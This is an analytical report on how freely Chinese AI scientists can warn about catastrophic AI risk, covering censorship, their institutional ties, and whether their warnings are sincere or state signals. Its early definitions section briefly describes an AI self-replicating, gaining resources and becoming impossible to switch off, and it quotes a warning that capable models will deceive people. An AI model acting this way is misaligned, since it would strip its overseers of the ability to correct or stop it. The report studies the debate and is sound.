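# How freely can Chinese scientists speak about catastrophic AI risk?

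## The scientists, their warnings and the posts they hold

Since 2023 several of China's best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have said in public that advanced AI could escape human control or end humanity. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and China's only winner of the Turing Award, his field's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Yao and the others hold posts in institutions that answer to the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, and the authorities censor public debate. Foreign readers therefore disagree about whether such warnings are the scientists' own opinions, criticism that the authorities could stop but choose to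 allow, or a message that Beijing wants foreigners to receive.

### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. People could use an AI system to cause such harm, for example by designing a pathogen or shutting down a power grid. An AI system could also act against the wishes of the people who run it in ways they cannot prevent.

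Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. This could happen without any malice on the system's part, because having more computing power, spare copies of itself and nobody able to switch it off may help a system pursue almost any goal. A sufficiently capable system might get all three before its operators noticed. Chinese regulators have described much the same scenario, according to NDTV's *Explained*, a Reuters report of September 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and much of AI, guided the drafting of a 2024 safety framework that describes a risk that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

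The warnings also refer repeatedly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. Some researchers expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, because a system good at AI research could improve its own design, and the improved version could do so again, faster.

Some of the dangers that Chinese experts discuss are outside the scope of this report. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of public policy, sorted AI risks into misuse, loss of control and "systemic" effects on society in an interview with *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. He called loss of control the most concerning. Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy debate, translated the interview into English. Systemic effects, such as people handing their thinking over to machines, can be serious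 without being catastrophic in the sense above.

Chinese terms for AI risk are also broader than their translations suggest. The word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a call for AI *anquan* may concern runaway machines, hacked servers or forbidden political content. "Loss of control" can also mean something milder than runaway machines. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that "we have already lost control" while machines were still rudimentary. He was talking about how hard it is to govern the behaviour of neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI.

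### Seven people

Yao is the most eminent of the group. Born in China, he spent thirty years at American universities before moving back in 2004 to join Tsinghua, where he created the Yao Class, a highly selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) describes him as perhaps the most respected computer scientist in the country, and Xi Jinping, China's leader, has sent him a public letter of praise. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao's current deanships and the post of Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. The university's Chinese-language notice of the same meeting, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), also gives Zhang's title in the Chinese Academy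 of Engineering.

Xue Lan is an expert in how governments handle new technology, not an AI scientist, so he relies on other people's technical judgement when he says that AI might escape control. He matters here because he is close to policy. Singer and colleagues call him an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

Zeng Yi works on brain-inspired AI and ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and has probably used the starkest language of the seven before foreign audiences. Many of his statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American advocacy group. MIRI compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the selection probably leans towards strong statements.

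The other three have had less attention abroad. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay drawing mostly on Chinese-language sources, profiles all of them. Huang Tiejun has written about machines surpassing the human brain since 2015. He chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory. 环球网's *智源研究院发布2026十大AI技术趋势* (2026), a Chinese news report on the laboratory's forecasts, still gave him that title in January 2026. Zhou Bowen spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and then led AI at the retailer JD.com. His staff profile, Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, lists his posts. Zhang Bo helped set up Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978.

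| Person | Field | Employer and post | Official or advisory roles | Latest source for the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao (姚期智) | Computer science | Tsinghua: dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and of the College of AI | Academician, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Tsinghua University, June 2026 |
| Ya-Qin Zhang (张亚勤) | AI and its industrial use | Tsinghua: chair professor, founding dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research | Foreign academician, Chinese Academy of Engineering | Tsinghua University, June 2026 |
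| Xue Lan (薛澜) | Public policy | Tsinghua: dean of Schwarzman College and of the Institute for AI International Governance | State Council adviser; has chaired the science ministry's AI governance committee | Pekingnology, summer 2026 |
| Zeng Yi (曾毅) | Brain-inspired AI, AI ethics | Chinese Academy of Sciences: professor, Institute of Automation | Member of the national AI governance committee; director of a Beijing AI safety institute | Singer and colleagues, June 2025; MIRI, July 2026, for his ethics centre at the academy |
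| Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) | AI, brain-like computing | Peking University: professor; BAAI: chairman | Heads the board of a state-backed laboratory | 环球网, January 2026 |
| Zhou Bowen (周伯文) | Language models, AI safety | Shanghai AI Laboratory: director and chief scientist; Tsinghua: chair professor | Receives a State Council special allowance for experts | Tsinghua University, August 2026 |
| Zhang Bo (张钹) | AI, robotics | Tsinghua: dean of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Academician, Chinese Academy of Sciences; formerly on an expert group of a state technology programme | Logogram, 2026 |

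Two of these entries are less certain than the rest. The source for Zeng's government roles is the 2025 account by Singer and colleagues, and the only source for Zhang Bo's deanship is Logogram.

### Who appoints them and who pays

All seven depend on the party-state, though not all in the same way. Five have their main or second post at Tsinghua and Huang teaches at Peking University, both public universities. By law, the Party committee leads a public university and the president works under the committee. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national objectives. Deans and professors are lower in the same hierarchy. They get their salaries, laboratories and student places through the university, and much of their research money from state programmes.

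The Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works, is even closer to the government. It is a state body directly under the State Council, and the central government appoints its president and is its main funder. As well as being a learned society, it runs research institutes across the country and is a very large public employer.

State-backed laboratories are a newer arrangement. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy for AI, reports that local governments from Shanghai to Shenzhen have set up such laboratories to speed up research and train people. BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are central to the AI industries of Beijing and Shanghai. These laboratories can hire from companies and work on the most advanced models, but a director who lost officials' confidence would have little protection inside the organisation.

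Some of the seven also have business interests, which, like the state, could influence what they say. Zhou founded a company, Frontis.ai, and Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells tools for making AI systems secure. Logogram points out that Zhang's role gives him a commercial reason to stress safety.

Chinese readers give great weight to the title of academician (院士, *yuanshi*), the highest academic honour in Chinese science and engineering. Existing members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or its engineering counterpart elect new ones, normally for life, and foreign nationals can become foreign academicians. The title is separate from any job. Yao, for example, holds it from the Academy of Sciences but works for Tsinghua. Journalists often mention the title first. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) opens by attributing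 Yao's view to "an academician at the Chinese Academy of Sciences" and names him only later.

Chinese ministries convene expert committees, made up largely of academics, for advice. These committees can draft principles and comment on rules, but they cannot legislate. Xue chaired the committee that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology on AI governance when it issued ethical norms in September 2021 that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan classes the document as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily represent the leadership's views. Still, such committees give scholars a hearing they often lack elsewhere. Sheehan finds that senior scientists in China tend to have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, while Chinese company executives have less ability, and less wish, to shape public debate.

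The party-state controls the posts and much of the money, but it also relies on the scientists who hold those posts to tell it what the technology can do. Yao, Xue and Zeng are prominent in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions launched in 2025 that represents China abroad on AI safety.

### The main warnings, 2023 to 2026

Several entries below refer to the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings held since 2023 at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang founded the series with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley. MIRI dates a discussion chaired by US Senator Bernie Sanders in Washington to 29 April 2026, but Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) gives 30 April, perhaps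 because of the time difference with Beijing.

| Date | Warning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Huang and Zeng sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models beyond GPT-4 | Logogram for Huang, MIRI for Zeng |
| May 2023 | Zeng and other Chinese figures sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI | Singer and colleagues |
| July 2023 | Zeng tells the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction | MIRI |
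| October 2023 | Yao and Xue co-author a paper on extreme AI risks, including extinction | Sheehan |
| October 2023 | Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists sign the first IDAIS statement, at Oxford | Sheehan |
| March 2024 | Yao signs the IDAIS statement in Beijing on red lines for AI development | Sheehan |
| March 2024 | Zeng says superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants" | MIRI |
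| July 2024 | Yao compares advanced AI to a new species that could eliminate humanity | Singer and colleagues |
| July 2024 | Zhou calls for an urgent rebalancing of AI research towards safety | Sheehan |
| 2024 | IDAIS holds its third meeting, in Venice | Tsinghua University |
| June 2025 | Yao warns that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" | MIRI |
| July 2025 | Yao says AGI is coming faster than expected and safety governance must improve | Jin |
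| 2025 | IDAIS holds its fourth meeting, in Shanghai | Tsinghua University |
| April 2026 | Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang join the IDAIS meeting in London on AI-enabled attacks | Tsinghua University |
| April 2026 | Zeng says at the Sanders event that no practical way exists to keep superintelligence safe enough | MIRI |
| July 2026 | Xue calls loss of control the most concerning AI risk in *People's Daily* | Pekingnology |

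Zhang Bo is missing from the table only because Logogram gives no date for his clearest statement, that AI with "subjective consciousness" would have "catastrophic consequences". The headline of Wang (2026), *知名院士，发出警醒* ("A well-known academician sounds a warning"), can mislead readers into expecting a warning about extinction. The article covers Yao's appearance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and the remarks in it concern how AI will change research and universities and do not mention extinction.

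### A minority among Chinese researchers

These seven do not speak for China's scientists as a whole. Singer and colleagues describe the outlook behind CnAISDA as a minority position in a policy world still heavily focused on development and competitiveness. RAND also finds that discussion of AI in Beijing is less abstract than in Washington and more concerned with economic and industrial uses. One cannot estimate from these seven how common the worry is, because they became familiar names in this debate by voicing it.

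Some of the disagreement is about timing. Gao Wen, a Peking University dean, has lectured on AI to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. In a 2021 paper on risks from AGI, he and his co-authors argued that if a system could repeatedly improve itself, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. At the 2024 conference where Yao spoke of elimination, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. The two positions are compatible, but they imply different levels of urgency.

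Others object to how the risk is framed. An essay on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that countries now compete over the definition of AI risk, and that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" is part of that competition. Tsinghua also employs most of the people in the first table.

The seven also disagree with each other. Huang supported the 2023 pause letter, but in 2025 he argued for building stronger defences instead of slowing AI down. He has also described AGI as a future "guardian" of human civilisation. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Zhang Bo treated AI safety as an immediate problem of unreliable systems and deepfakes, and dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons.

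Chinese companies have had less to say. Sheehan found in 2024 that they had published relatively little safety research, unlike their American counterparts. There are exceptions. Yao Shunyu (not Andrew Yao), the chief AI scientist at the technology company Tencent, told a Hong Kong conference in 2026 that models would soon be capable enough in biology to do real harm, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*, a Vietnamese news report.

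## What limits Chinese experts' public speech about AI

The formal limits on what Chinese professors may say apply to every subject, and few mention AI. Employers enforce most of them. In 2018 the Ministry of Education issued ten rules of conduct for university teachers. One forbids teachers to undermine the authority of the Party's central leadership or contradict its policies, in class or anywhere else. Another forbids them to publish or pass on "erroneous views" in lectures, at forums or online. The rules do not define an erroneous view, so the university and its Party committee decide what counts as one.

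Universities also teach their staff the rules. In 2024 the Party committee of Donghua University in Shanghai compiled staff study material containing a speech by Xi, cases of teachers breaking the ten rules, and notices about research misconduct.

An online complaint can lead to punishment. Times Higher Education's *Silence is not the way to quell a Chinese social media storm* describes an academic, whom it calls Professor W, whose messages about China's "Four Great Inventions" (paper, printing, gunpowder and the compass) appeared on a question-and-answer site. The university found W guilty of making incorrect statements to students and of moral misconduct, and suspended W from teaching and taking new postgraduates for two years. For a scientist who runs a laboratory, two years without new students could be as damaging as losing a grant.

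Tsinghua, where most of the seven scientists work, went further with Xu Zhangrun, a law professor who wrote a series of essays criticizing Party policies and Xi Jinping. He lost his teaching and academic duties in March 2019 and came under investigation, according to ChinaFile's *What Does the Punishment of a Prominent Scholar Mean for Intellectual Freedom* (2019). In July 2020 police took him from his home and held him for six days, accusing him of involvement in prostitution, a charge critics considered fabricated. He reportedly lost his post two days after his release, according to Times Higher Education's *Outspoken law scholar stripped of Tsinghua duties*.

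Speaking in private is not always safer. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, describes the case of Zhu Hengpeng, an economist at a state research academy. He is believed to have disappeared into custody in April 2024 after disparaging the economy in a private group on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Some reports say he also alluded to Xi Jinping's mortality, so it is unclear which remark led to his reported detention. Like the AI scientists, Zhu was an expert inside the system, and his standing did not protect him. His case and those of Xu and Professor W show what an employer or the police can do to an academic, but they have no direct connection with warnings about AI, because the three had spoken about the economy, politics and history.

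### Signatures, travel and foreign contacts

The charters of China's two national academies let them withdraw the title of academician from a member who harms the national interest, a phrase broad enough to cover speech. In 2019 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a directive on the conduct of all scientists. It instructs them not to sign opinions or proposals on matters they do not understand, and to get their employer's consent before announcing a breakthrough. It also prohibits them from hiding technical risks when they promote their results, so a scientist could cite it in defence of a warning. A computer scientist who signs a statement about AI is unlikely to break the rule on signatures as written, but officials could use it more easily against a signatory from another field.

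Academics at public institutions also need approval to travel abroad for work. A 2016 policy eased the quotas on their trips but kept the approval requirement. When Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang joined the IDAIS meeting in London in April 2026, their university presumably knew where they were going and why, but government officials may not have read the statement they signed there.

Another law restricts foreign non-governmental organisations in China. Since 2017, Chinese people and institutions may not take money from one, or act on its behalf in the country, unless it has registered an office or filed its activity with the authorities. The police administer this law, which could give them power over any meeting that a foreign charity pays for in Beijing or Shanghai.

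Political disputes unrelated to AI safety can cut Chinese experts off from foreign contacts. In March 2026, China urged a boycott of a leading American AI conference over a sanctions dispute, according to a South China Morning Post headline in a Hoover Institution list of AI news.

The authorities can also stop people from leaving the country. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, reports that executives of Manus, a Chinese AI company, could not leave China while officials investigated its sale to Meta, which the government later blocked on national security grounds. The exit ban concerned the sale, not anything the executives had said. But Wang, a human rights researcher, thinks such episodes teach people in the industry to keep quiet. She also cites Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who withdrew from public view after criticising financial regulators. It is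 harder to say whether scientists draw the same lesson, since professors usually have no company to sell, though they do need to travel.

### Deleted posts and closed accounts

Private companies do much of China's daily censorship. Batke and Edelson, in *II. Service-Level Censorship*, explain that messages on WeChat or Weibo, a site like X, never leave China's networks, so the "Great Firewall", which filters foreign traffic, does not filter them. The platforms check the messages themselves and take instructions from the authorities. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) mentions a leak of 718 such instructions to one video platform, LeTV, from 2017 to 2020.

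According to *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), software screens content first and human reviewers decide the doubtful cases. Law, an exiled Hong Kong activist, recounts that a WeChat user joked to a colleague about Xi Jinping and immortality, and the colleague never received the message.

People in China used to have a fair idea of which opinions would get them into trouble. China Digital Times' *CDT 2025 Year-End Roundup* (2026), which draws on an archive of deleted Chinese articles, argues that this has become much harder to predict. According to the roundup, censors now act against any discussion that might get out of hand, including explanation and mild suggestions. If this is right, experts have a reason to censor themselves for fear of punishment, even on subjects that no rule forbids.

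In the autumn of 2025, a campaign made more subjects risky to discuss. The CAC told platforms to act against content that "excessively exaggerates negative and pessimistic sentiment", according to The New York Times' *China Punishes 'Excessively Pessimistic' Social Media Users*. The campaign covered posts, videos, livestreams, comments and hashtags. Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) reported that within a week four influencers with very large followings had lost their accounts on several platforms. Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025) later reported that at least one of them was off social media only temporarily.

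The campaign against pessimistic posts could in principle have covered a prediction that machines may eliminate humanity, but the people whom the Times describes had talked about other things. Two recommended a life with less work, one said that marriage and children made no financial sense, and one observed that China's quality of life lagged behind the West's. The CAC also objected to the idea that "hard work is useless". A warning that AI will make workers worthless is closer to that idea than a warning about extinction is.

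### The case of Lao Dongyan

Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua, is the clearest example of an academic whom censors have silenced for criticising a use of AI. In October 2019 she read that the Beijing subway planned to use face recognition to sort passengers at security checks. She objected in an essay on her public WeChat account, *The hidden worries of facial recognition technology* (Lao, 2019), arguing that in China the government in effect controls any personal data a company holds, and that the people who control it have selfish desires and weaknesses like anyone else. The essay circulated widely. The next year she led homeowners on her housing estate against compulsory face recognition at the gate, according to China Digital Times' profile *Lao Dongyan*.

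During the Covid-19 pandemic, Lao began posting about the health codes, the phone apps that decided who could move around. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance* reports that censors deleted one of her posts in May 2022 and that she posted again two days later, asking China's highest judicial authorities to pay attention to the privacy risks. Taiwan News reported that censors removed the transcript of one of her speeches two hours after it went up. In September 2022, a month before a Party congress, her Weibo account, which had more than 400,000 followers, was emptied. Chen, in *Another China policy critic vanishes from social media ahead of party congress*, could not establish who had emptied it or why, and Lao declined to comment.

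Lao was back by July 2024, with about 800,000 followers. On 26 July the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security published a draft plan for a national cyber ID, a single state-run system for verifying people's identity online, and invited comments until 25 August. Lao compared it to the health codes and wrote that it could turn internet access into "a privilege that requires permission to enjoy". Her post was removed and Weibo muted her account for 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan*. Weibo also acted against Huang Yusheng, another Tsinghua professor who had objected. *Former aid to New York governor arrested, Released journalist detained again* (2024), a Freedom House bulletin, adds that censors removed more than eight critical articles and that 67 apps began testing the system on 1 August, less than a week after the comment period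 opened.

Wang writes that state media attacked her, but Biometric Update attributes the attacks to "government-aligned social media communities", which could mean nationalist users acting on their own. An attack in an official newspaper would be a much clearer sign that the leadership was displeased. The deletion and the mute do not depend on which version is right.

On 27 August, after widespread opposition, the authorities said that the ID would be only one way to prove identity and that people could still use the internet without it. Lao also kept her job, unlike Xu. China Digital Times still described her as a Tsinghua law professor when it listed her August 2025 Weibo essay among the year's most notable censored pieces.

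Lao and the seven scientists work in similar institutions, and all of them have warned about AI. Lao objected to how the police and the internet regulator use the technology. Yao and Zeng describe a machine that escapes everyone's control, including the government's, so an official can read their warning without feeling accused.

### What censors have removed about AI

According to Wang, censors have deleted articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China is turning into an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world, or warned that heavy use of AI in creative industries will lower the quality of the work. Wang names no titles or writers, so readers cannot check whether censors objected to these arguments or to sharper remarks in the articles.

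Accidents are also a sensitive subject. Posts about self-driving car crashes have drawn wide attention and then disappeared, according to The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article. The Times suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists because they are promoting AI as a source of economic growth. It also reports that state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement, in which English workers destroyed machines in the early nineteenth century.

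Most of these complaints concerned existing policy or something that had already gone wrong. People can still discuss a good deal openly. Wang accepts that worries about job losses and scams appear in public, especially when the speaker presents them as responsible governance. When a Chinese court ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a man because AI had taken his job, the case got wide coverage.

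Writing about AI catastrophe also circulates in China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* counted Chinese articles about four well-known Western essays on advanced AI. It found more than 20 each on "AI 2027", a scenario of an American-Chinese race to superintelligence, and "The Adolescence of Technology", which sets out the main risks of powerful AI. The other two essays, both on strategy, had 13 and six. These numbers are small for a country of China's size and leave out any articles that censors removed, but they show that the subject is not taboo. The Star reports that Xi has told Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control", which gives some protection to anyone who uses similar words.

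None of the deletions above involved a warning of extinction or loss of control. That is only weak evidence that censors leave such warnings alone, because the public record of censorship has large gaps. China Digital Times added 425 items to its archive in the year to December 2025 and calls them a fraction of what disappears. Its editors watch the accounts that censors are known to target, so they are unlikely to prioritize a computer scientist's account.

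### How much criticism gets through

The best-known measurements of Chinese censorship suggest that it mainly targets discussion of collective action, rather than criticism as such. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services in 2011, before censors could delete them. They later checked which posts had disappeared and found that about 13 per cent had. They also sorted the posts into 85 topics and looked at sudden surges in discussion of each. When a surge concerned an event that had brought people together offline, or might do so, censors deleted a much larger share of posts than usual, including posts that supported the government. Harsh criticism of leaders and policies was no more likely to be deleted than other posts.

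One of their examples, which had nothing to do with politics, was a rush to buy iodised salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident, prompted by a rumour that it protected people from radiation. Censors removed posts about the rumour at a high rate. The researchers think the censors were concerned that large numbers of people were acting together without the government's direction.

In a second study, published in *Science* in 2014, the same team opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts of their own. This let them see which posts software held back before publication, something they could not see in the first study. Posts about collective action were again the most likely to be missing, whether they supported or opposed the government.

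A scientist's warning about superintelligence should usually pass by this standard, since the scientist isn't asking anyone to gather or strike. A call for taxi drivers to block driverless cars would fail because it asks people to act together. The salt rumour suggests that a warning could also become unwelcome if it frightened enough people into doing something.

The first study used data from before Xi became Party leader in late 2012, and later research has qualified its result. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) re-examined the 2011 data and argued that much of the criticism that survived censorship concerned policies on which the government had asked for comments. In *Who Not What*, Gallagher and Miller (2021) studied how a social media company chose which users to report to the authorities. They found that who was speaking often mattered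 more than what the person said, and that influential people attracted particular attention. This finding should concern a famous academician more than the 2013 result does.

Evidence from the 2020s mostly consists of individual cases. China Digital Times lists posts that were removed but does not count those that stayed up, so its archive cannot show whether the share removed has risen from 13 per cent. Some recent cases fit the collective-action account, such as Lao's post on the cyber ID, which was part of a wave of public opposition. The campaign against pessimism fits it poorly, because advice to work less or stay single is not a call to protest.

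Economists have had a similar experience. In late 2023, when the recovery from the pandemic looked fragile, censors deleted several popular articles on the economy and Weibo warned some users against "badmouthing" it, according to China Digital Times. In July 2026, police briefly questioned Zheng Yuhuang, a former Tsinghua professor, during a paid lecture in Beijing. People online assumed that his gloomy forecasts were the reason, but he said that somebody had reported an illegal gathering, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. Economic forecasting became riskier for experts as the economy weakened. Talking about AI risk could become riskier too if it began to threaten something the leadership cared about more.

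### Control or consent

Wang uses much of this evidence to argue that China's AI debate is quiet because of state control rather than public agreement. In a 47-country survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Wang says such figures should not be taken at face value. The state made AI a national priority and censors articles that contradict its aims. It has also broken up the kinds of independent organisations, including labour groups and networks of rights lawyers, that turn private worries into public pressure elsewhere. Chinese users can complain about a product or a lost job, but they cannot easily organise against the policy behind it.

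Her argument shows that silence in China is poor evidence of agreement, but not that people would object if they could. The Star's article gives other reasons for their optimism: AI services in China are useful and mostly free, and people who have grown much richer within a lifetime tend to associate new technology with progress. Control and real enthusiasm could both contribute, and a survey cannot separate their effects.

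Wang's argument is also stronger for the public than for experts. She accepts that experts may advise "within politically permitted boundaries", and those boundaries are arguably fairly wide where the government has not made up its mind and still needs advice. That would fit Sheehan's finding that senior scientists have a strong voice in policy. Wang would answer that experts can advise officials but not pressure them, because an adviser who is ignored has no independent organisation to turn to, and no court or newspaper that would take up the cause against the officials.

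Weibo muted Lao while the cyber ID policy was still a draft, which shows that critics can be silenced even before a policy is settled. She had a large following and public anger on her side, whereas the AI scientists mostly speak at conferences and in official forums. They have also avoided some subjects, and outsiders cannot tell how much of their freedom depends on that.

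## Independent view, tolerated dissent and state signal: how they differ

Yao, Zeng and the others can evidently say in public that AI might end humanity, because they have done so for years and kept their posts. It is harder to establish why they say it and why officials let them. More than one of the three usual explanations (independent view, tolerated dissent and state signal) can be true of the same warning, although they are often treated as rivals.

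An independent view is one the speaker holds for their own reasons and would hold regardless of what the state prefers. Tolerated dissent is public disagreement with current policy that the state could silence but chooses not to. State-sanctioned signaling is speech the state requests, approves or arranges because it wants an audience to hear it.

"Independent view" describes where a warning came from, "tolerated dissent" describes what the state permits, and "state signal" describes how the state uses the warning. A warning can therefore be both sincere and sanctioned. Suppose a scientist has feared loss of control over AI for years, and a ministry that wants China to look responsible sends her to Geneva to say so. She can believe every word while the ministry uses her speech as a signal, so proof of either her sincerity or the ministry's purpose would not disprove the other.

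Dissent and signaling can overlap too. Leaders who are thinking of changing a policy might let a professor attack it in public to see how people react. But a warning that agrees with current policy is not dissent, however alarming it sounds. A scientist who says AI must remain under human control, for example, is repeating a demand in the science ministry's 2021 norms.

### A test for each reading

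The test for an independent view is whether the scientist would say the same thing if the state preferred silence. Being willing to do so is good evidence of conviction. A scientist who would keep quiet may never have believed the warning, or may believe it and be afraid to say so. The test is stricter than the definition, because a scientist can hold an independent view and still fail it.

A statement is tolerated dissent only if it contradicts current policy and officials noticed it, could have stopped it, and chose not to. Contradiction is easier to establish with a published regulation than on a subject like superintelligence, where it is harder to know what the policy is.

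The test for a state signal is whether the scientist would have spoken without being asked. This works for speeches that officials commission, but it misses cases where a state newspaper reprints a scientist's unprompted warning for its own purposes. The reprint may be a signal even though the original was not, so the two need to be judged separately.

Three invented speakers show how the tests work. Professor Lin has written about AI escaping human control for fifteen years, and she started long before officials took an interest. The foreign ministry now quotes her because her concerns support its case for global rules. Mr Shen, a ministry official, reads out a speech his department wrote about keeping AI under human control. Dr Tao, who teaches at a provincial college, writes on his blog that the national drive to put AI into everything is reckless. The blog has a few hundred readers, and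 nobody has tried to stop him.

| Invented speaker | Would they say it if the state preferred silence? | Does it contradict current policy? | Would they have said it without a request? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor Lin, the believer | Probably | No | Yes | Independent view that the state also uses as a signal |
| Mr Shen, the official | No | No | No | State-sanctioned signaling |
| Dr Tao, the critic | Probably, until someone threatens him | Yes | Yes | Independent view, and perhaps tolerated dissent |

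Lin's classification is only "probably" because she began writing when officials were indifferent, and speaking without encouragement takes less conviction than speaking against opposition. Shen may privately agree with every line he reads, but the tests only classify his speech. Tao's blog counts as tolerated dissent only if somebody in authority has read it and let it stand. We also can't infer much from his case about how far a famous academician could go, since influential speakers attract more attention.

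### Inside advocacy

Many Chinese experts practise inside advocacy, which none of the three readings describes well. They press for policy changes through posts, advice and public argument that the system accepts, without challenging its authority. For example, a professor on a ministry's expert committee might argue that companies should have to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, when no rule requires it. She disagrees with current policy, but "tolerated" is too weak a word because the ministry appointed her to find fault with its drafts. Her argument is not necessarily a state signal either, since the ministry asked for her advice but not for this particular proposal, and may not want anyone else to hear it. She also has to choose arguments that officials might accept, so even a sincere view may come out in a form she would not have chosen herself.

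The AI safety association CnAISDA shows how the categories can overlap. Singer and colleagues write that leading Chinese AI thinkers built it themselves and that it still faces substantial challenges at home. A member who speaks at a foreign conference could be representing China to foreigners while also trying to win over sceptical officials in Beijing.

### Elmgren's rules for reading Chinese experts

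Karson Elmgren, one of Singer's co-authors, studies China at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and previously worked at OpenAI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Karson Elmgren*. In Logogram, he explains how he interprets public statements by Chinese scientists. He expects experienced people to avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, so he infers little from a lack of open disagreement. He also accepts that prominent people sometimes repeat an assigned message without necessarily agreeing with it. But where the top leaders have not reached a clear opinion, he thinks intellectuals have considerable leeway within their own fields, and he takes what they choose to say as some indication of what they think.

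This last rule is hard to apply because outsiders have to judge whether the leaders have made up their minds. Two readers who disagree about that will draw opposite conclusions from the same speech.

Elmgren also considers that some experts may talk about AI safety mainly to place themselves among the world's farsighted technologists, a motive that has little to do with the state. He finds this more likely for people whose engagement with the subject is more recent and less substantial. Such a person speaks without being asked, and so would pass the test that rules out signaling, but may not hold the view very seriously.

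Long engagement and substantial engagement do not always go together. Huang has written about AI safety since 2015, but Elmgren notes that Huang's laboratory, BAAI, has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou took up the subject in public more recently, but his Shanghai laboratory does some of the best work in China on testing models for dangerous abilities. Elmgren's rule gives mixed results for both men, and I doubt that outsiders can judge them much better.

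Elmgren thinks the warnings are quite unlikely to be mainly a trick to persuade foreigners that China is being careful. Anyone attempting that would presumably make sure foreigners heard the warnings, but most of the statements he cites are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms. Many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, with no promotion in English.

This is a good argument about the three scientists he profiles, but he chose them partly because Western media had covered them less than others. The argument is weaker for Yao and Zeng, who have given some of their strongest warnings to foreign audiences. Warnings to a Chinese audience could also be a different kind of signal, because the leadership might want Chinese companies or local officials to hear that AI needs tighter control.

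### Establishment intellectuals

English-language readers know China's dissidents far better than its mainstream thinkers, as the Sinica Podcast's *The Search for the David Brooks of China* points out. They may therefore expect a Chinese expert with independent opinions to sound like a dissident, and doubt the independence of anyone who does not.

Historians of China call the people in between "establishment intellectuals". Cheek, a historian at the University of British Columbia, recalls that Merle Goldman, a leading scholar of the subject, had concentrated on intellectuals who criticised the Party, while he and Carol Hamrin wanted to study those who worked with it. They asked why such people collaborated with the top leaders and what the two sides clashed over. Their book, *China's Establishment Intellectuals* (Hamrin and Cheek, 1987), covers a range of people from the Party centre through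 Party intellectuals and establishment scholars to figures on the fringe. These groups differed in how close they were to power, and the seven AI scientists would probably belong among the establishment scholars.

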